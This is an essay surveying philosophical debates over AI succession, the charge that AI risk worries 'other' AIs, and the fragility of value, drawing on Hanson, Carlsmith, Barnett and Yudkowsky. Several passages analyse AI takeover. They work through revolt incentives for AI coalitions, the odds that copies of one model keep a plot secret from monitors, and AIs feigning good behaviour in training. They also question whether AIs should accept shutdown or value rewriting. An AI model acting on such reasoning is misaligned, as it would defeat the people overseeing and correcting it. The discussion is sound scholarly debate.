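*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report published that December, places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. The reporters spoke to two of the guests, so their account need not depend on Musk alone. They report that Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. The physicist Max Tegmark had already described Page's views and the insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Slashdot's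 *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the book on Page's "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Musk repeated the story under oath on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the exchange to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of the insult. His court filing, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), had dated the exchange to 2013, in wording that closely follows Isaacson's. He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that Page thought this would be fine so long as AI survived.

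There is decent evidence that Page used the word. The evidence that he was content with extinction is much weaker, because it comes from Musk, who was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to see OpenAI's founding as a defense of humanity.

Musk accepted the accusation and took humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares would give the cosmopolitan reply, agreeing with Page about the worth of conscious machines but objecting to the killing and to a contest for resources that something with worthless goals might win. Musk may since have moved closer to Page. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a summary of a long interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk no longer seems so concerned about whether humans survive and will be okay with the future if the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also calls Musk an unreliable narrator.

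### Hanson's case

Robin Hanson argued for this charge in two 2023 articles for the online magazine Quillette. In the first, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means marking a group as alien and dangerous because it differs from one's own. People do this, he says, when they expect a conflict and think a united front will serve them better than trading and negotiating. He blames some of the fear on dislike of the idea of a metal mind, and some on ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

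Hanson expects something close to lawful capitalism, in which many organizations offer many AIs. The makers and their customers will suffer most of the harm when an AI misbehaves, so they will test and monitor it. He also expects them to shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs will have to fill social roles that humans created for one another.

He doesn't need the AIs to be kind. Working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their property, and Hanson thinks altruism isn't the main reason they don't. They fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who starts one such revolution has to worry about being the target of the next. Suppose a coalition would gain *G* from a successful revolt and lose *L* from a failed one, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. Even a coalition with no morals will revolt only if

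*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If an AI would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it needs better than a 90 percent chance of success for breaking the law to be worthwhile. This deterrent works well while humans control the courts, the police and the army. If AIs come to run all three, their chance of success rises and their loss from failure falls, and AIs that used to obey the law out of self-interest may have a selfish reason to stop.

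Hanson also considers a peaceful change, in which AIs slowly grow richer than humans and end up running civilization. He observes that many critics would reject this even if the AIs had earned their positions fairly, under the rules we now use to decide which people are in charge. His charge of prejudice is most convincing here, because someone who would object no matter how fairly the AIs had risen or how good their lives were is favoring humans as such. A cosmopolitan would not object on those grounds, but she would still want to know what the AIs planned to do with their power.

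The second article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, takes its title from Moravec. Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that people are wrong to picture them as rival aliens. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in us codes for our behavior and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says we are giving AIs our tendencies toward laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. Hanson thinks it is an evolutionary mistake to fight our AI descendants for being strange, because natural selection favors creatures that favor their descendants.

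He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because space people will eventually outnumber Earth people and might kill them. He says it makes no sense to take Earth's side against space people before any exist. That is a fair reply to a person who objects only to the settlers living in space. But powerful AIs might arrive soon enough to kill people alive today, and a person with no prejudice against space settlers could still refuse to launch ones who were likely to come back armed.

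Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias criticized the biology in his argument. One asked whether selection would favor animals that adopted infants at random from their whole species. It wouldn't, because the infants they raised would mostly carry other animals' genes. It also isn't obvious why anyone should want what natural selection favors.

Another reader there asked how Hanson knew that AIs would inherit humor, love and the rest, and whether he would support them only if they did. If his support depends on this, he too judges successors by what they inherit, and he differs from Yudkowsky mainly in his forecast. If it doesn't, he has to explain why he wouldn't also welcome a paperclip maximizer.

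Hanson also argues that human values will drift so far that our own descendants may be as foreign to us as AIs. Human values have already changed enormously, and he thinks the changes were caused mostly by competition, accident, and economic and technological change, and little by reasoning. These forces will keep changing our values with or without AI. On this view, a person who fears AIs but not her distant human descendants is treating similar strangers differently.

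### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton defends a version of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humanity. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
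3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He said that this could go well or badly, and that we can choose whether to see the successors as offspring to be proud of or as something foreign and horrifying.

These steps amount to a forecast that people can dispute. For instance, governments have agreed on particular bans without sharing a view of the world. But even if Sutton is right that succession is coming, it doesn't follow that we should be pleased. His fourth step, like Page's contest among minds, is a prediction about who will have power and doesn't cover what they will do with it. Whether we should be proud of our successors therefore depends partly on facts about them, not just on the attitude we choose.

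### Carlsmith's verdict

The most careful examination of Hanson's charge is by Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He reconstructs it like this:

1. People worried about AI risk fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to (a) kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and (b) pursue values that would leave the future worth almost nothing.
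2. Neither (a) nor (b) is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favoritism toward one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks the second premise is where the real disagreement lies. He first clears Yudkowsky and his allies of simple prejudice against silicon minds.

Difference can also be a good reason for fear. If you don't like murder and Bob does, you are right to worry when Bob gets power. Carlsmith knows that people have often wrongly feared harmless strangers, and he wants us to be wary of doing it again. But he points out that even campaigns against racism usually appeal to something that the two groups share, such as being persons or being able to suffer. That appeal still excludes things that lack the shared trait. Any account of why it's fine to own a laptop but not a slave has to mention a difference between them.

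Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little support for his claim that AIs will resemble us, and moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with values like ours. A con artist can fit into an office without sharing his colleagues' values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans will keep working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Even if AIs don't resemble us, Hanson expects competition among them to produce a varied and interesting ecosystem. Carlsmith questions whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips alone.

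He takes the argument about human drift more seriously. If it is true, then without AI our descendants would eventually build a world that we would find worthless even on full reflection. Anyone who cares about the long future would then have a reason to influence the values of future humans too. So the consistent response to Hanson may be to worry about future humans as well as AI, although Hanson had hoped people would worry about neither.

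Hanson describes such influence as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith answers with a boulder that is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He concedes that current AI training looks less like this, since it reshapes a system that already exists, and that the worry about brainwashing is more serious there. He also admits that he feels uneasy about steering the values of future people, and he thinks work on AI alignment should prompt the same unease. (He goes on to ask whether the fragility of value would justify the same fear of other humans.)

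Drift is relevant only to (b), the worry about what the future will be worth, because people ten generations from now can't murder anyone alive today, however strange they become. To dismiss (a), Hanson has to rely entirely on his claims about how AIs will behave and what will restrain them.

### Would the ancient Greeks approve?

Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make their descendants more like themselves. Most of us are, but Carlsmith thinks gladness is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't give them different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be grateful that we hadn't interfered, but their gratitude would be no reason to think we had done well.

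Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad to have left our values alone. Perhaps they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have convinced him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, leaving the future alone worked out well for the Greeks because later generations reached, by reasoning, values the Greeks could also have accepted.

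Hanson can't use this version, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. If he is right, the Greeks might think it over carefully and still be appalled by us. His advice to follow their example then amounts to accepting a future that would appall us too. (Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be.)

A cosmopolitan Greek could also take a view somewhere in between. She might still believe that we neglect the gods and honor the wrong people, but recognize that we have friendships, theater and philosophy, and that our lives are worth living. If human drift usually looks like that, it is much less frightening than a paperclip maximizer. Hanson would need to show that AIs will keep as much of what a stranger could appreciate as we have kept from Athens. He tries to show this with his claim about cultural inheritance, which Carlsmith finds under-argued.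 But humans who could redesign their own minds might drift much further than the descendants of Athenians did.

### Do AIs form one group?

Prejudiced people tend to see outsiders as all alike. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett says that AI risk writers make this mistake and that Carlsmith missed this part of Hanson's argument. Barnett observes that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't because they have different interests and don't see themselves as one side. He expects AIs to be just as divided, and future conflicts to have both humans and AIs on each side.

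He draws several conclusions about stories of AI takeover. In one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, "Alex" sometimes means a single copy of a model and sometimes all the copies together, which assumes that they act as one. If the copies don't act as one, AIs planning a revolt risk exposure each time they approach an accomplice, as human conspirators do. And an AI trained to catch deception has no special reason to side with deceivers just because they are AIs.

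If a plot needs *n* accomplices, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 percent, a plot with 100 accomplices stays secret about 37 percent of the time, and one with 700 almost never does. These figures assume that the accomplices decide independently. If they are copies of one model and all respond to the invitation in the same way, the plot has a 99 percent chance of staying secret however many there are. Copies of one trained network have much more in common than smart people do, so Cotra has a reason to group them that has nothing to do with prejudice, although copies with different tasks and information may still make different choices.

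One commenter replied that Barnett assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. Without that assumption, the commenter thought, the outcome could look much the same to us even if AIs never formed a united group. An AI that doesn't care about people may keep quiet about a revolt because it hopes to share the gains. AIs could also fight one another and destroy what humans need to live, as Christiano feared. Hanson himself accepts that a coalition of AIs and human allies could seize most property and leave most people to die.

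Barnett's objection seriously weakens scenarios in which every AI automatically joins a revolt, and it supports using AIs from different sources to monitor one another. Someone who expects a takeover can still answer it by explaining why enough AIs would cooperate, or why divisions among them wouldn't protect us. The objection does much less to weaken the worry about the long future, because a thousand rival AIs with worthless goals could waste the galaxy's resources as thoroughly as a single AI could.

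### Second species, aliens and empty machines

The way people picture AIs can make them seem naturally united and hostile before anyone has argued that they would be. Carlsmith's companion essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, opens with what he calls the most succinct argument for AI risk, which is that advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. People often make the same point by comparing AIs to aliens on their way to Earth, or by warning that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

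Carlsmith likes this comparison as a prompt for intuition but says the logic is far from airtight, partly because we get to build the aliens. Chimpanzees never had the chance to choose our training or test us first. The word "species" also suggests that AIs are a single group with shared interests, which Barnett disputes. The comparison still shows that a less powerful species can end up depending on the goodwill of a more powerful one, even if the stronger species hates no one.

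Carlsmith wishes there were room for other responses. In the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, a filmmaker visits a wild octopus every day until she reaches out a tentacle and touches his hand. Carlsmith admires that gentleness and would like people to meet AIs with some of the same curiosity and respect. He also discusses *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among bears for thirteen summers, loved them, and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but they didn't return his feelings.

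AIs will be harder to read than bears. Developers train them to seem human, and an AI may gain by seeming friendlier or more conscious than it is. A gentle approach to such a mind therefore needs some protection against being fooled, much as Christiano warned in 2018. (How to treat AIs that may matter morally is a separate question that Carlsmith and others have also taken up.)

Carlsmith also criticizes his own side's imagery. AI risk writers usually present the paperclip maximizer as "a voracious, empty machine", which subtly encourages readers to feel that a factory is killing them. That might be accurate, but some AIs that kill people might be conscious, and would then be more like an enemy soldier, who has fears and a family and may still have to be stopped. This image makes the cosmopolitan claim easier to accept than it should be, because readers have no one on the other side to feel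 sorry for.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that film, advertising and product design usually portray intelligent machines as white. They suggest that when white audiences imagine being surpassed, they imagine beings who resemble the group they regard as superior. That doesn't fit neatly with Hanson's diagnosis, because the machine people fear may then look much like a conqueror of their own kind. But films and stock photographs are weak evidence of the reasons Yudkowsky or Carlsmith would give for being afraid.

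## Whether fragile value condemns other humans too, 2024–2025

Hanson argued that people who fear AI should find their own distant descendants just as foreign. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith extends the question to people alive now. If a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values is worth almost nothing, and your neighbor's values differ slightly from yours, then a future strongly optimized for her values is worth almost nothing to you, just as a paperclip maximizer's would be.

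Carlsmith doesn't believe that fragile value condemns his neighbors. He wants to know which part of the usual case against AI stops it from applying to them. The answer matters for the cosmopolitan claim because someone who can't trust their neighbors with the future can hardly promise to welcome aliens.

### How small differences become large ones

The argument relies on what AI risk writers call extremal Goodhart, the tendency of two measures that agree in ordinary cases to come apart when someone pushes one of them to its extreme. Let *T* be the true value of an outcome and *W* a slightly wrong measure of it. Among familiar options, a high *W* is a good sign of a high *T*. A superintelligence searches a far larger space for the highest possible *W*, and the correlation may not hold there. If it fails completely, then

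E[*T* | *W* is at its maximum] ≈ E[*T*]

So the winning option is worth, on average, about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is almost nothing. Carlsmith warns that the argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation fails, which later theorems address. But the argument sets no minimum size for the error in *W*, so it also applies to differences between humans.

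Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks moral theories mostly agree on familiar cases but diverge on unfamiliar ones. People built the theories to fit those familiar cases, so nearly all of them recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. He compares them to train lines that share several stations before heading to opposite sides of the map.

People whose values agree on ordinary choices can want very different outcomes when they have much more power, as two kinds of utilitarian show. A classical utilitarian wants to maximize total happiness minus total suffering, while a strict negative utilitarian wants only to minimize suffering. A cure that raises happiness by 5 and cuts suffering by 10 is an improvement of 15 by the first standard and 10 by the second, so both support it. If they controlled a galaxy, the classical utilitarian would fill it with happiness, while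 the negative utilitarian could end all suffering by emptying it of life.

The harm needn't be mutual, though. The classical utilitarian sees the empty galaxy as the loss of everything, but the negative utilitarian considers a galaxy of bliss without suffering as perfect as the empty one, and objects only if the bliss comes with some pain.

In 2009 Yudkowsky listed contact with reality and boredom among the things whose loss could make the future nearly worthless. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe of people having ideal experiences inside experience machines, or one ideal experience repeated forever. If they would still accept such a universe after full reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards.

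Even people who agree about almost everything might still come into conflict. Classical utilitarians could disagree about exactly which state of mind is the best pleasure, and each faction would then see the others as filling space with the wrong one. Ordinary selfishness also divides people, since each person wants good things for themselves.

If value is fragile, your later self is no safer than other people are. A book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change your values slightly, and not because you learned anything. If you took fragility strictly enough, you would trust only the person you are at this moment, and you would have to take control of the universe immediately.

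Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to start out with a tangle of conflicting drives and to resolve the conflicts by reflecting, with results that depend on accidents. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so reflection could lead to many different goals. Carlsmith observes that humans also have conflicting drives, and that reality doesn't correct their goals either. The remaining difference is one of degree, because humans have similar bodies, genes and brains and share much of their upbringing, so they start out closer to one another than to an AI.

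A person who fears AIs and trusts her neighbors therefore needs some amount of difference, *t*, that a good future can tolerate, with

*h* < *t* < *a*

Here *h* is the largest difference among the humans she trusts, and *a* is the smallest difference between them and the AIs she fears. A cosmopolitan also needs some aliens to fall below the threshold *t*, although they share neither genes nor upbringing with us. Difference isn't a single quantity. By most measures a human sadist is closer to you than a music-loving alien, yet he would do much more harm if he ran a galaxy. Still, extremal Goodhart by itself gives no value for *t*, so it can't distinguish the humans she trusts from the AIs she fears.

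Some people who expect AI to kill everyone are exasperated by arguments over whose values it should serve, which they compare to fighting over a poisoned banana. Carlsmith agrees that people should sometimes drop such disputes and unite. Still, people have a lot of experience with one another and very little with powerful AIs. If human differences matter less than the fragile-value argument implies, that is a reason to doubt what it implies about some AIs. He thinks a great many humans would make a future far better than paperclips. Soares must also reject the strictest version of the argument, since he gave humanity, left alone, more than an 80 percent chance of a utopia. He wasn't imagining one person in charge, though.

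### Which assumptions produce the problem

Later in 2024, Carlsmith distinguished two claims that the argument conflates. The first is that people with slightly different psychologies might still have somewhat different values after full reflection. The second is that a future intensely optimized for one set of values might be worth little by the standards of a slightly different set. Either claim can be true without the other. The argument also assumes that powerful agents will optimize that intensely.

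| Do people still differ after reflection? | Does a small difference ruin an optimized future? | Is the optimization extreme? | What this means for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Each person's ideal future is nearly worthless to the others |
| No | Yes | Yes | Anyone who reflects fully would make a future the others endorse |
| Yes | No | Yes | People disagree about the best future but see worth in one another's |
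| Yes | Yes | No | Small differences may do little harm, though large ones still can |

Only the view in the first row implies that other humans are equivalent to paperclip maximizers. The view in the second row is reassuring only if people actually reflect before they act, because a machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips does just as much damage even if, on reflection, it would have preferred something else.

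The last row shows why paperclips are a poor guide to near misses. Paperclips have so little to do with human values that even a halfhearted effort to make them produces nothing people value. But an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave just as we would want until it applied those ideas to very unusual situations. Someone who always pictures paperclips may therefore come to think that tiny errors are as dangerous as enormous ones.

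Extreme optimization is also a bigger assumption than it sounds. It usually means imagining an agent that always gains from more resources, cares about the future without limit, and judges actions only by their results. Most people aren't like that, and an AI doesn't have to be either.

### What it takes to exempt other humans

Perhaps people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky, for example, would settle their dispute about experience machines. Carlsmith calls such agreement a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

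The reason they would agree also matters. If good moral reasoning leads every mind to the same values, it should lead AIs there too, and the young Yudkowsky was right not to worry. If people would agree because they share a biology and an upbringing, then most aliens would not share those values, and neither would AIs unless training on human writing gives them a similar enough start. A cosmopolitan needs the range of starting points that lead to these values to include strange aliens but exclude the AIs she fears, and nobody has measured that range.

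Another hope is that most desires are easy to satisfy. Bob can enjoy only so many houses, and once he and Sally have all they want for themselves, nearly the whole universe is left for their wider concerns. This deals with selfishness but not with the utilitarians, whose goals could use every galaxy. After people meet their modest desires, those whose goals require the most resources decide what happens to the rest.

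If this hope works for humans, Carlsmith asks, could developers give AIs easily satisfied desires too? Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of what it wants from a tiny part of the universe, and the last 1 percent grows in proportion to its share, *x*. Once it has the tiny part, its satisfaction is

0.99 + 0.01*x*

An agent that is 99.5 percent satisfied with half the universe would risk losing everything to fight for the other half only if its chance of winning were above 99.5 percent. An agent whose satisfaction equals its share of the universe would fight at anything above 50 percent. So an AI with bizarre tastes could still be fairly safe to live alongside. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes in a later essay, that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Humans seem just as likely to have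 such a preference.

A third response is to keep anyone from getting total control. People have never all shared the same values. They rely on laws, checks and balances, and the fact that nobody is strong enough to rule everyone else, so they don't need to know what a neighbor would do as a superintelligent dictator. Carlsmith suggests that AI alignment is therefore partly a problem about the balance of power.

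Sharing power prevents the worst outcomes, but if value is strictly fragile, it doesn't leave anyone with much. Suppose you control a share *s* of the universe, and what others do with their part is worth a fraction *w* of what you would do with it. The whole is then worth

*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*

to you, where 1 is the value of a universe run entirely your way. If strict fragility is true, *w* is about zero. Divide the universe equally among eight billion people, and each of them gets an eight-billionth of the possible value. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a cosmic-scale tragedy if humanity ruins all but a billionth of the universe. By that measure a perfectly fair division among humans would be a tragedy for every one of them, which is a good reason to doubt that *w* is zero. If it is one half, the same division gives everyone about half the possible value.

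Many people feel that rivals produce something better by sharing a world than by dividing it into separate plots. They may be right, but Carlsmith hasn't found a convincing explanation of why this would help someone whose own values have no power.

A commenter on the 2024 essay thought the comparison with humans was a reason to worry less about AIs. They argued that if newcomers with different values make you worse off by reducing your share of power, then ordinary population growth should be bad for you. The commenter doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. They felt the same about a world of 80 billion agents of human ability, 90 percent of them AIs, unless the AIs were warlike, stood apart from human culture or united against humans.

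This is persuasive about newcomers who trade with us and live under the same laws. It is less persuasive about the distant future, because people can benefit from a crowded world today and still dislike what the crowd does with the galaxies. The benefits also depend on having something to offer. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so powerful that humans have nothing they want and no means of defending themselves. In that case, as Carlsmith says, good values need some power behind them, though not total control.

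The solution that best suits a cosmopolitan is to value variety and other people's success by their own standards. This raises *w* directly, since your neighbor's galaxy is then worth something to you because it's hers. Some AIs' galaxies would have value too, if those AIs have lives of their own or make room for beings who do. Variety alone isn't enough, since nobody wants a galaxy filled with the digits of pi or television static, even though neither settles into a repeating pattern.

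But this reply gives up the strict thesis. Someone who values variety in this way has to admit that a galaxy of contented people in experience machines is worth a fair amount, even if she would never join them. That is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky said about contact with reality in 2009. The reply also protects only one side. Your love of variety makes you happier with your neighbor's future, but it doesn't make her leave any room for yours. (Carlsmith goes on to ask what kind of niceness, and what boundaries, would do that.)

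### Taking values only from humans

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed letting a superintelligence act on what humanity would want on reflection, as a way for people who disagree about the future to avoid fighting over it.

According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would extrapolate what everyone now alive would want and act only where most of them agreed. Nearly everyone would presumably want not to become paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. It would not intervene on pizza toppings if people still disagreed about them. Yudkowsky thinks this target is much too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence.

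The plan relies on people agreeing about the most important things, and Arbital admits that they might not. Perhaps 90 percent of humanity would, even after full reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves and hurt them. Yudkowsky suggests a safeguard:

1. The AI works out what everyone would want. The reflective values of the people who contributed to the project then accept or reject the result as a whole.
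2. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person that would use unchecked power without caring about others. The contributors' values vote again.
3. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that most humans have values he would find appalling even after everyone has reflected. His concern doesn't depend on extremal Goodhart, since cruelty and selfishness are enough to justify it.

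A small minority could be just as dangerous under the wrong rules. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one version of Bostrom's "parliamentary" model, in which different values bargain over what to do. In that version, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as anyone else's heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, failure is worth

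0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe is worth zero, so they would do better to hand over the whole future in exchange for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point.

A cosmopolitan may have the more basic complaint that animals, aliens and artificial minds count under this plan only as far as humans turn out to care about them. In the essay *CEV*, a critic who gives great weight to suffering says people often ask why we can't trust the process to notice the suffering of wild animals and simulated minds, and then do the right thing. The critic worries about the conclusions it might produce, but accepts that cooperation means not getting everything you want. If humans on reflection were indifferent to some kind of mind, enormous numbers of those minds might suffer without having a say.

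Arbital offers three replies to people who want to include other mammals. First, if we would come to care about animals on reflection, the AI will protect them anyway, and if we wouldn't, including them would lock in a mistake. Second, the animals' own reflective values might be horrible. The entry imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world where today's animals become god-emperors over suffering subjects. Third, people who don't care about animals may think it unfair to give animals votes, so those who do care should use some of their own influence to protect them. Since few people would gain much from hurting animals in such a future, a determined minority could probably stop it.

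The entry concedes that the first two replies would equally justify an AI that took its values only from the people who built it. The argument therefore depends on the third reply, which is about avoiding conflict. Living humans can oppose the project or get angry about it, and other mammals can't. Giving every living person an equal say is also supposed to be a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

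A commenter on the entry doubts that equal votes stand out enough from the alternatives, since others could as easily propose counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so the proposal seems poorly suited to keeping them from fighting. The commenter also doubts that a richer future would remove the conflict, because many people care about what happens in the whole world as well as in their own lives.

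The entry is also inconsistent about power. It includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose anything, partly because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people, but chimpanzees are powerless too. And if votes go to those who could cause trouble, a strong AI has a better claim to one than a chimpanzee does, whether or not the AI feels anything.

The best defense is that we can care about a being without putting it in charge, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of minds unlike ours. This works well for parasitic wasps, but it would be much harder to justify to conscious machines or aliens who had reflected as carefully as we had and disagreed with us.

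Reflection might also lead humans to values that are, as *Time to think about ASI constitutions* warns, "quite alien or undesirable from our current perspective". Yudkowsky would say that in that case we had learned something. His metaethics lets him approve of changes that come from knowledge and argument and reject those with irrelevant causes, such as indigestion. That answers the problem of the later self, but it resolves the problem of neighbors only if their reflection and ours lead to similar values.

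### Whether anyone should have to be fit to rule

All of these arguments ask what a being would do with absolute power. In a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith argues that an AI shouldn't have to pass this test. (He was about to take a job at the AI company Anthropic.)

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a world optimized very hard for long-term goals that aren't quite right would be roughly worthless to humans, and that AIs built with current methods would probably end up with such goals. But he sees no need to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that people could safely let optimize every galaxy with no one able to stop it. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. A sovereign wouldn't meet that standard even if its values were perfect, because it would still take over.

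He thinks an AI can still refuse to seize power despite small errors in its values that would be disastrous in a sovereign. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some unusual cases. If the AI uses the concept to rule out lies, the difference matters only when it meets one of those cases, and even then the result may be harmless. Two people, Bob and Sally, probably have slightly different ideas of honesty too. If you trust Sally to be honest in a strange situation, that difference is a reason for some doubt about Bob, but not for expecting him to lie.

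Carlsmith compares two uses of an image classifier. It can recognize new photographs of cats quite reliably, even if it does so in a way no human would. Using it to find the most catlike image possible is riskier, because that pushes its odd concept of a cat to the extreme. A rule against lying works more like recognition. An honest person rules out lies and then decides on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

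So he wants critics to show that obedience is fragile, meaning that a slight change in what makes an AI safe would probably turn it into a catastrophic power-seeker, even though it had behaved identically in training. He hasn't seen a good argument for that. In 2025 he thought the AIs then in use followed instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, and that stronger systems that were similarly reliable could help a lot with safety research.

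An AI with a long-term task and a rule against lying may still find a way to take over without lying, or may decide that the task matters more than the rule. It may also behave well in training only because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Alien motives make all of this harder to predict. Carlsmith thinks depending on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives is extremely dangerous, and he wants to move to a safer method as soon as possible.

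Yudkowsky says that the 2025 book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he argues that current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that shares nearly all our values but leaves out music. He expects an AI to get some of its goals roughly right in training and then to want something very different once it has more options. This makes the human case much less awkward for him. If AIs will miss by a wide margin, *a* is large, which leaves plenty of room for a *t* that includes the neighbors and perhaps some aliens. But his fear then depends on a forecast about training, which a critic can dispute while agreeing that value is fragile.

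Carlsmith's alternative raises a problem for cosmopolitans. He admits that it gives AIs a role like that of servants, held in place by their own motives instead of chains. His standard for safe behavior includes letting people shut them down or rewrite their values. Humans also differ in their values, and we don't think worse of them for resisting death or brainwashing. If some AIs are moral patients, we need a reason why they should accept what no neighbor would, and the most plausible one is that a neighbor can't take over the world.

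## Tolerating agents with different values, 2024–2026

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether people owe AIs a tolerance like the one they show their neighbors. People leave their neighbors alone without first checking what those neighbors would do with a galaxy's worth of resources. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) His answer gives the cosmopolitan welcome a second meaning, which is respect for agents whose goals a person doesn't share, even if she sees no worth in anything they make.

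Having good goals doesn't make an agent respectful in this sense. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian, such as an AI, would have a reason to kill everyone, because it could use their atoms to make more happiness. He hopes most people would hold back because they are nice, meaning that they give other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. On this view, if aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them.

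Carlsmith takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, who practice something like factory farming. Yudkowsky presumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter all the aliens on his way out. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to be nice by default, but Carlsmith sets that forecast aside and asks what niceness requires of people.

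Tolerating agents with different values doesn't require adopting everyone's preferences. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because it would have to give weight to a sadist's wish to hurt people.

### The people who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines a society much like ours with one extra group, which appeared in the 1960s and has grown since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of paperclips in their garages and living rooms, and the rich ones own warehouses.

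Liberal norms, in the political philosopher's sense, give nobody a reason to stop agents with different values unless they are breaking the law or hurting someone. A liberal tolerates stamp collectors and noise music fans on the same terms. Carlsmith describes these norms as dividing the world into areas that belong to different people, such as their bodies, homes and property. He calls a wish about what someone else does inside her own area a "meddling preference". Anyone who ranks whole worlds by how much happiness or beauty they contain will have many such preferences, because each person's area is part of the world.

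An AI that kills people or steals from them crosses those boundaries, so it violates the norms that protect the paperclip collectors. Those norms also permit an unusually strong response. You may kill five people who break into your house to murder you, if nothing else will save you, but you may not run over five people on the road because you need to reach a hospital. Carlsmith adds that the case of AI is less clear-cut, because people would have created these attackers themselves, without enough care.

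Widely shared norms therefore support using force against AIs that kill people much more strongly than they support stopping AIs whose values would merely waste the long future. To isolate the second worry, Carlsmith imagines that the collectors are more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and that their honest trade makes the whole society richer. Within a few decades they will hold more power than all other groups combined, but he stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. Other people keep secure backyards that are enormous by today's standards, while most of the universe becomes paperclips.

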